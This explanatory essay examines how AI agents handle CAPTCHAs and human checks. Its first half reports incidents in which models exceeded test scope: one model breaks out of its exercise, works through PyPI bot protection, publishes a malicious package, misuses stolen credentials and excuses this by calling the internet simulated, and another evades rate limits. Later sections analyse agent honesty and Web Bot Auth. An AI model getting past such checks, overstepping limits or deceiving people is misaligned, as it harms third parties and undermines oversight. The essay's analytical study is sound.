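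In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment and a timeline of the run's 1,881 actions. Mythos 5 reached the internet at action 30. From action 85 to about 300, it tried one email provider after another to get an address for registering with PyPI. It then looked for a phone number to give to an email provider, and briefly for money to pay for one, but found neither. It eventually registered an address with another provider and published the package between actions 1,395 and 1,450. Fifteen outside systems installed the package.

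Anthropic's assessment mentions PyPI's "bot protection" but does not describe the CAPTCHAs, so the details come from journalists' accounts of the transcript. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic reveals rogue AI agents hate CAPTCHAs, just like you*, Mythos 5 first had to type five letters from an image and later choose between pictures of crocodiles, then frogs. El Destape's *Anthropic reveló la falla de sus agentes de IA rebeldes*, an Argentine report, adds that Mythos 5 encountered a slider after passing the first check.

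The accounts disagree about whether the model passed the letter CAPTCHA. TechRadar writes that it failed, while RBC-Ukraine's *Небезпечна помилка Anthropic* reports that it read and entered the characters correctly. Both could be true, since a website can reject a session after a correct answer, so a failure doesn't show that the model couldn't recognise what it was shown. Inc. Russia describes the model trying to work out why the server kept rejecting challenges that it thought it had solved.

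Estimates of how much of the run the agent spent on CAPTCHAs also differ widely. Inc. Russia puts it at about 150 of the transcript's 1,022 pages, or 15%. Colin Fraser, a data scientist who reviewed the document, estimated about 95%, according to El Destape.

Anthropic's timeline makes the higher figure, 95%, unlikely for the whole transcript. More than a quarter of the actions came before the model started on email providers or after it had published the package, and it spent others looking for a phone number and money. The timeline doesn't rule out 95%, because some actions fill many more pages than others. The lower figure may be too low, because the timeline highlights nothing between actions 560 and 1,395, and the model may have spent much of that stretch on CAPTCHAs.

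### The CAPTCHA delayed the agent

Mythos 5 eventually got past the CAPTCHA, but several outlets gave the impression that it had failed. RBC-Ukraine writes near the top of its report that an ordinary bot-protection system was able to stop the model, then describes how it got through and published three versions of the package. TechRadar also reports that the model eventually passed, but in an article with a section headed "Stopped by CAPTCHA". El Destape's headline says that CAPTCHAs defeated the agents. *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too* (Capelouto, 2026) calls the model "stumped", which is fair for part of the run but not for its outcome.

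Mythos 5 failed the CAPTCHA repeatedly before passing it and uploading the package. PyPI's security systems automatically removed the package, after less than an hour according to Anthropic's corrected account. By then the model had obtained a security company's credentials from one of the 15 systems and used them to open the company's database.

The delay may still have prevented some harm. The session timed out while Mythos 5 was preparing another malicious package, and an easier registration would have left it more time to do so. Some of the challenges came from hCaptcha, and the run fits that company's argument about raising an attacker's costs better than it fits the headlines. How much the delay helps depends on whether the agent has a deadline, since an agent with no time limit and a large budget would have published later.

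### How the model treated the check

The published excerpts show Mythos 5 treating the check as an obstacle and as a clue to where it was. At action 81 it wrote that the bot protection "smells like the REAL internet". At the next action it reasoned that if it was on the real internet, publishing the package would be a real attack, and "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution", as Anthropic quotes it. It then concluded that the internet was probably simulated, for reasons that included unfamiliar security certificates and a system date in 2026.

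The model objected to the attack. Neither Anthropic nor the press quotes a passage in which it considers that PyPI wants a human at the keyboard and that this might apply to it. Such a passage may exist somewhere in the 1,022 pages, but if so, it didn't change what the model did.

Later excerpts read like someone debugging a program. The line "WHAT THE HELL IS WRONG WITH THE ANSWERS?" shows that the model saw the rejection as a fault to find and fix. TechRadar quotes it as proof that the model feels frustration, but one line of text can't establish that. El Destape reports that the model suspected the test had been broken on purpose, and later discovered that it had kept repeating challenges after getting what it wanted from them.

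Anthropic's researchers also went back to action 81 and inserted questions from a human. Mythos 5 estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. Asked why it was going ahead, it lowered the estimate to between 1% and 2%, wrote that registering a throwaway account wasn't the harmful step, and wrote that it would abort if it met "genuine-looking identity verification". In the original run, which contained no such questions, it continued after meeting human-verification challenges and requests for a phone number. The statement about aborting came from a different continuation, so Mythos 5 didn't strictly break a promise, but the statement was a poor predictor of what the model did in the original run.

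This attitude is partly excusable in a capture-the-flag exercise, because the organisers put obstacles there for the model to overcome. If PyPI had been simulated, its CAPTCHA would have been too. In July, Anthropic accepted roughly this explanation and wrote that Claude believed the registry was part of the simulation. In September it withdrew the claim, saying that it should not have inferred the model's beliefs from its statements about them.

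The September experiments gave Anthropic good reason to do so. Researchers showed the outputs from the run, one at a time, to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of them likely to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly labelled only 1% that way. The researchers also replayed the moment when it committed to its plan, with stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time either way. So the belief that everything was simulated can't fully explain why it carried on.

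### GPT-5.6 Sol's account registrations

OpenAI (2026) describes an evaluation that the UK AI Security Institute started on 25 July. The institute told agents to compromise three connected simulated environments and retrieve a flag. It gave them internet access so that they could download tools, but didn't say what else they could use it for. It later identified 19 events in which agents exceeded the scope of the test. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the others involved another developer's models.

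In one of the two, GPT-5.6 Sol registered accounts with outside companies that provide internet addressing and tunnelling, which makes a private machine reachable from the public internet. OpenAI mentions no verification step, such as a CAPTCHA, email confirmation or phone check, for any of these registrations.

As with Operator's registration at a cloud provider, it is unclear whether GPT-5.6 Sol faced any check. The providers may have used none or relied on invisible scoring, or OpenAI may have left the step out of its short summary. These registrations show that the model would open accounts without being asked, but not how it behaves at a CAPTCHA.

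In the same event, according to OpenAI, the model attempted workarounds for a limit on the number of requests and for account recovery. Websites use request limits, like CAPTCHAs, to hold back automated traffic, and the model seems to have treated this barrier as a technical problem too. OpenAI doesn't quote the model's reasoning, so it is unclear whether the model considered the limit a rule.

### Differences from consumer products

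| | Mythos 5's run | A typical consumer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Help from a person | Nobody took part during the run | A user who may be able to take over |
| Task | Break into a company's systems | An errand such as shopping |
| Safeguards | Safety training, but no misuse classifiers | Safety training, classifiers and product rules |
| Length | 1,881 actions | Usually far fewer |
| What the developer told it | Simulation, no internet | Real websites |

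The absence of a user matters most for CAPTCHAs because OpenAI trained Operator to hand them back to the user, and Anthropic says that Claude in Chrome leaves them to the user. Mythos 5 had no user to ask, so its failure to ask doesn't show that it would ignore a user who was present.

Another Anthropic experiment suggests that permission to stop can greatly change a model's behaviour. An internal research model's target machine had shut down, and in the original run the model went on to attack other companies' systems. Researchers replayed the run with an instruction that the model could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. In replays that started when the model discovered the shutdown, it gave up within four turns every time. In replays that started later, when it was already debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns 40% of the time. Anthropic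 doesn't report trying this with Mythos 5 at the CAPTCHA, which would have been closer to a hand-back.

The safeguards missing from the run matter less for a consumer agent at a CAPTCHA than for an agent given a hacking task. Anthropic found that its cyber classifiers would have blocked the hacking run almost immediately, because the instructions described an attack. Claude Code's auto mode, which checks each action before the agent carries it out, would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions. But a request to buy shoes contains nothing for a cyber classifier to detect, and Anthropic doesn't say whether auto mode would deny a click on "Verify you are human" during the purchase. Whether a consumer agent refrains from that click depends mainly on its training and the product's rules.

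Anthropic estimates that the runs in its four incidents each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Few people leave an agent on one task that long, but OpenAI's always-on Dots are meant to keep working while the user is away, so run length distinguishes the incidents from ordinary use less reliably than it did a year ago.

### Which findings carry over

The capability finding generalizes best to commercial agents. Unlike the models in Song and colleagues' simulator, Mythos 5 faced a commercial service's real bot detection and got through, so a commercial CAPTCHA is not a reliable barrier to a capable model that keeps trying. A single run with many failed attempts doesn't give a useful pass rate. A browser agent limited to clicking and typing might do worse, since Mythos 5 could write and run its own programs.

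Anthropic's tests of reminders are probably relevant to any long session. Researchers replayed the run from points near its harmful actions and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it read, but only 40% of the time when three of its own turns followed the reminder. A product's rule about CAPTCHAs could weaken in the same way if the model reads it once, hours before encountering a CAPTCHA. Nobody has published a test of this, and a rule the developer trained into the model may hold up better than one given in a message.

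The wording of a prohibition also seems to matter. In another of the incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that it had mistaken for its target. When researchers replayed the attack, evidence that the company was real made no difference. A banner saying that access was not permitted cut the rate at which the model engaged with the site from about 69% to 23%, and a note from the operator cut it to zero. A CAPTCHA sets a task without stating that agents are prohibited, which may make it easier for a model to treat it as one more step. Stating the rule in words next to the CAPTCHA might change how models respond, and this would be easy to test.

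The evidence closest to ordinary computer use comes from Anthropic's review of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. In about one in 4,000 of Mythos 5's practice episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds that the website was simulated. These episodes were concentrated in tasks on a graphical interface, some of which had a flaw that made the intended solution unavailable. When that happened, the model fabricated data, guessed passwords or bypassed logins and warnings. The websites were in fact simulated, and Anthropic doesn't mention CAPTCHAs. But tasks in which a blocked web page keeps the model from finishing an errand resemble a shopper's session much more than capture-the-flag exercises do.

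Anthropic had also prepared training tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, and that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It did not use them to train the released version of Mythos 5, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy. That version's training also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions, and staff found it much more usable. Anthropic now calls leaving the tasks out a mistake. Consumer products face the same trade-off, because users dislike an agent that keeps stopping to ask, and handing control back at a CAPTCHA is one of those stops.

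None of this shows how often other models would behave this way. When researchers replayed the moment at which Mythos 5 had committed to publishing the package, it refrained from publishing about 23% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 refrained every time. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that the environment was fake.

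## Whether clicking "I am not a robot" misrepresents the agent

When ChatGPT agent ticked Cloudflare's verification box in July 2025, it wrote to its user that the step was necessary "to prove I'm not a bot". Many people found this funny because it looked like a lie. Whether it was a lie depends on what the click communicates and what information the website already has about its visitor.

### What the label asserts

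The simplest view is that the click is a false statement. A person who ticks the box beside "I'm not a robot" endorses that sentence, as they would with "I am over 18". When software ticks the box, the sentence is false. Futurism took this view, writing that the agent passed the test by identifying itself as human.

The checkbox in logkn's post was labeled "Verify you are human"; "I am not a robot" comes from the post's title. The label is an instruction, so it can't be true or false, and the first-person claim appears only in the agent's commentary to its user. But the instruction makes sense only if the reader is human, so a visitor who follows it gives the impression of being human.

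Futurism also mentions the possible defense that an AI agent may not be a "bot". Most users in an old programming thread had argued that bots generally just execute their programming, while AIs make decisions. This distinction might make "I'm not a robot" true on a very literal reading, but it doesn't help an agent that clicks "Verify you are human". Website owners who install these boxes also want to know whether a visitor is automated, however sophisticated the automation.

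The commentary is good evidence that the agent had read the label and knew what the check was for, but much weaker evidence that it meant to deceive anyone. Before GPT-4 lied to the worker it had hired, it reasoned that it should not reveal that it was a robot. The published commentary from ChatGPT agent contains no similar reasoning. The agent seems to be explaining a form field, much as it might write that a shop needs a postcode to calculate delivery. Although the website receives the same click either way, that would make the click careless more than dishonest.

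### The click as a trigger

A common defence is that nobody treats the click as a statement that the user is human, since Turnstile's result depends on browser data. On this view, the box is a button in a technical procedure and its label hardly matters.

This is right about how Cloudflare decides, but it doesn't settle what the click means. Websites also ask visitors to tick "I have read the terms and conditions", and a visitor who ticks it without reading them has made a false statement, even if the site's owner never believed it. ChatGPT agent also didn't always treat such checks as ordinary buttons. At Walmart's press-and-hold screen, which had no puzzle either, it asked the user to take over.

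If the background checks are what matters, honesty depends on the information the browser sends them. Browsers send a user-agent header, a line of text that identifies the software making the request. When Willison logged a visit by ChatGPT agent on 4 August 2025, this line matched the latest version of Chrome on a Mac and didn't mention OpenAI, but another header gave the operating system as Linux. At first glance, ChatGPT seemed to him to be dishonest.

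Agents commonly send Chrome's user-agent string. Cloudflare wrote in May 2025 that they often do this because they have no clear way to identify themselves as partly automated browsers. The web standard discourages the practice, but it also lets a website treat a borrowed string as a request for pages tailored to that browser. An agent that runs Chrome can name both Chrome and itself, as in Cloudflare's example, which adds "MyBotCrawler/1.1" after the Chrome version. OpenAI left its agent's name out of the string and put it in a separate signature. The product's developers made that choice, so it isn't evidence about the model's honesty.

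### Acting for a person

One could argue that it doesn't matter whether the agent or the user ticks the box, because the user is human, may be entitled to use the website, and could have ticked it in a second. Cloudflare's terminology gives this argument some support. Its May 2025 post defines an agent as "an orchestrated browser or software program" and gives two examples, Chrome on a person's computer and OpenAI's Operator. No one thinks a person misrepresents Chrome by using it to tick the box. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent*, an entry in its public directory, likewise lists the agent's access as "intermediary", which means end users can control it.

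The comparison with Chrome fails because a person using Chrome reads the label and decides to click. Logkn had apparently asked for a file conversion, and the published screenshots don't show logkn also giving permission to pass a check for humans. The user in the early Operator video did know about the challenge and declined to take over. OpenAI had trained Operator to leave CAPTCHAs to the user, which suggests it didn't think the agent's answer was just as good.

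The argument also doesn't account for why many websites have the check. Mozilla (2026) argues that bots do harm because they can operate beyond human scale. Having to tick every box personally limits how many accounts someone can open. Delegating the clicks to agents removes that limit, even if the person is real and honest. The website loses almost nothing, though, when an agent clicks the box for a single restaurant booking.

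A website also can't tell from the click whether a person is behind the agent. Nobody took part in Claude Mythos 5's run while it was registering accounts. In August 2026, Cloudflare announced an identity tool, cloudflare.pay, to address this problem in online shopping. Roberts (2026) reports in *Cloudflare just launched a permanent ID tool and wallet for AI shopping* that it lets merchants confirm that an agent is acting on a customer's behalf. PYMNTS's *Cloudflare Issues AI Agents a Wallet and Identity* quotes the company's chief executive, Matthew Prince, saying it links an agent to "the human or organization" that owns it. If merchants need a separate tool for this, ticking a box was never good evidence that an agent was acting for someone.

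### When the website already knows

A false statement deceives nobody if the listener already knows the truth. OpenAI's agents can identify themselves to websites by signing their requests, using a method called Web Bot Auth. It works like this:

1. OpenAI creates two matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a fixed address on chatgpt.com.
2. Each time the agent's browser requests a page, OpenAI's software uses the private key to sign details of the request, such as the website's domain and an expiry time. The signature that Willison captured also covered the page's path and was valid for one hour.
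3. The browser sends the request with three extra headers. One names chatgpt.com as the signer, one lists the signed details and identifies the key, and one contains the signature.
4. The website, or a company that protects it, retrieves the public key and checks that the signature matches the request and has not expired. An impostor can copy the name but can't produce a matching signature without the private key.
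5. If the signature is valid, the website treats the request as coming from OpenAI's agent and applies whatever rule the owner has set.

For the fourth step, DataDome's *Signed, Sealed, and Delivered* recommends that the website get the key through a channel it already trusts rather than from an address supplied in the request, because an impostor could supply its own address.

Large protection services do the checking for their customers. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* explains where website owners can find its remote browser in each service's settings. Akamai lists it as "ChatGPT Agent". Cloudflare lists it as "dots, OpenAI" in one menu and "ChatGPT Operator" in another. An owner looking for ChatGPT Work therefore has to look under the names of other OpenAI products, two of which no longer exist.

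Akamai's *The new reality of automated traffic* explains that site owners can allow, challenge, delay or block a request even when its signature is valid. Signing can even make an agent easier to block. Lee writes in *The age of agents* that Cloudflare always gives its own signed remote-browser service a bot score of 1, which means the traffic is certainly automated. An agent designed above all to pass as human would have good reason not to sign its requests.

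### Signing in July 2025

The argument from recognition works for logkn's case only if the agent was already signing its requests and Cloudflare was checking them.

OpenAI was signing Operator's requests by May 2025, when Cloudflare quoted an OpenAI engineer saying that the company signed all of them. According to DataDome's *Detecting & Authenticating ChatGPT Agent*, OpenAI unveiled signatures for the newer ChatGPT agent on 25 July. The security company Castle published a signed request from the agent timestamped 1 August, three days before Willison's. The agent was therefore signing at least some requests by 1 August, and probably by 25 July.

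Logkn's post seems to date from that same day. EnterpriseAM, a news outlet, wrote that the user had shared the screenshots "on Friday", and the last Friday before the first press reports, on 28 July, was the 25th. The session could have taken place a few hours or several days before OpenAI's announcement, and OpenAI could have started signing before it announced the feature. Nobody has published the headers from the session, so it is unknown whether they included a signature.

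It is also uncertain whether Cloudflare would have checked the agent's signature. According to Cloudflare's *Message Signatures are now part of our Verified Bots Program* (1 July 2025), the company was then verifying signatures only for websites on its Free and Pro plans. Cloudflare also wrote that its bot-management product does not challenge verified bots, so the box in logkn's screenshots might suggest that Cloudflare had not recognised the agent. But the box appeared while the agent was filling in a form, and a website's owner can set Turnstile to appear in a form for every visitor. Cloudflare introduced a separate category for signed agents only in late August, with ChatGPT agent among the first members.

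The claim that Cloudflare already knew is plausible but unproven for July 2025. The claim is much stronger for OpenAI's remote browser in late 2026 on websites that check signatures.

### Where signatures fail

A signature identifies the agent only to websites that check it. The MIT AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agents and their documented features, records that ChatGPT agent signs every request but can also send a generic user-agent line like Chrome's. HUMAN Security's profile of ChatGPT agent lists it as "Cryptographically Verifiable" but also notes "Network Traffic Appears Human". To a small website without a protection service, the agent may look like an ordinary visitor using Chrome. OpenAI warns that intermediate servers can fail to pass on the signature headers, so even a website that checks for them may not receive them.

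The method is also unfinished. *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2026), from the internet standards body IETF, was still a draft in September 2026.

Agents that run in the user's own browser are harder for websites to identify. OpenAI's allowlisting instructions cover its remote browser, but not the Chrome add-on that operates the user's tabs. DataDome notes that such agents connect from unpredictable IP addresses, so a website can't recognise them by address. An extension can sign its requests, and Cloudflare has published code for one that does. But if a developer gave every user a copy of its private key, it would soon lose control of the key, and anyone who extracted it could impersonate the agent.

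An agent in the user's own browser is easier to regard as the user's instrument, because it works with the user's cookies and accounts, often while the user is present. But it is also the kind of agent a website is least likely to notice. If it ticks "Verify you are human" without asking, the website may reasonably conclude that the account's owner did it. Anthropic's instruction that Claude in Chrome leave CAPTCHAs to the user avoids this problem.

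A signature can also identify only the remote browsing platform, which Lee explains may do the signing. A website that receives a request signed by Browserbase can tell that an agent is using Browserbase, but not which model is choosing the clicks or what the user wants.

### Honesty towards the user and towards the website

ChatGPT agent told its user, logkn, what it was doing, and logkn could have stopped it, but none of this commentary reached the website. The researchers testing GPT-4 could likewise read its reasoning about the hired worker, and GPT-4 still deceived the worker.

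The MIT index records separately whether an agent identifies itself to humans and whether it identifies itself by technical means. For ChatGPT agent, the technical entry describes the signatures. A signed agent can be honest with a website and still mislead its user, for instance by claiming it passed a check that it failed.

In the Operator system card, OpenAI forbids users to use the agent to misrepresent to others "the extent to which they are engaging with an agent". Read broadly, this rule could cover a user who tells Operator to tick "I'm not a robot". But it is part of a clause about fraud, scams and spam, so OpenAI was probably thinking more about people being deceived than about web forms. OpenAI also forbids users to bypass protective measures in its own services, but the card states no matching rule for other websites.

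The rule applies to users and does not describe a test of the model. It fits logkn's case poorly, because the published screenshots don't show the user asking the agent to misrepresent anything. If the agent decides on its own to tick the box, a rule for users leaves nobody clearly responsible. Anthropic's limits on human impersonation apply to Claude's own conduct, but they concern social media and similar platforms.

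### Asking whether the traffic is welcome

A 2026 proposal would make it less important whether a visitor is human. Cloudflare is developing Private Access Control Tokens (PACT) with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify, according to Thubron's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Edge, and Firefox to tackle bot traffic* (2026). Thubron says the new question is whether the traffic should be welcomed.

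In Mozilla's account of the design, a website only has to confirm that a visitor can't exceed a limit on requests, not identify the visitor or their software. The limit has to depend on something an attacker can't easily obtain in bulk, such as a paid subscription, a verified phone number or an account in good standing.

Mozilla calls a company that already knows the user has such a thing an Anchor. The Anchor gives the user's browser a batch of anonymous tokens. When the browser visits another website, it exchanges a token for a credential from that website's Moderator, the party that enforces the limit. The Moderator learns that one of the Anchors it trusts issued the token, but not which one. The credential contains a hidden balance. On later visits the Moderator can check that the balance is high enough, then raise it for good behaviour or lower it for abuse, without learning the exact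 figure or linking the visits.

An agent could carry its user's credentials, and the user would remain accountable for what the agent does. Alternatively, the agent's operator could become an Anchor and vouch for its own agents. The agent would not have to claim to be human in either case.

People could still give false answers, but of a different kind. Suppose a website allows 50 page loads an hour per credential. If a person loads 10 pages and their agent loads 40, neither has misrepresented anything. Twenty agents sharing the credential would still get only 50 page loads in total. Someone who obtained 19 other people's credentials as well as their own could load 1,000 pages, but would misrepresent who was behind the request whenever they used a borrowed one. An Anchor could also answer falsely, by endorsing users who have no subscription or account. The Moderator can't see which Anchor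 endorsed the user, so Mozilla suggests scoring Anchors from encrypted, aggregated data.

Accounts of the proposal differ on what a token would prove. Thubron writes that tokens would come from websites with strong knowledge of "personhood" and would show that a human is involved or that an agent is acting for one, though he adds that it is unclear what this knowledge would mean in practice. Under that account, an agent that nobody is directing gives a false answer by presenting a token, even if it stays within every limit. It may be answering truthfully if the token is evidence only of something scarce, as Mozilla describes it.

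PACT would also be of little use to a website that is really meant only for humans, such as an opinion poll, because an agent carrying its user's credential would look the same as the user. IETF's *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026) describes a different compromise, in which the website can tell that a visitor is a bot from an approved group but not which bot it is, so the poll could exclude it.

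Mozilla describes PACT as a sketch that still needs detailed specifications and a rigorous privacy and security analysis. Under PACT, websites could still use CAPTCHAs to give a first credential to visitors without suitable tokens. A newly started remote browser that doesn't carry its user's tokens could easily be one of those visitors, and its agent might face the same "Verify you are human" box.
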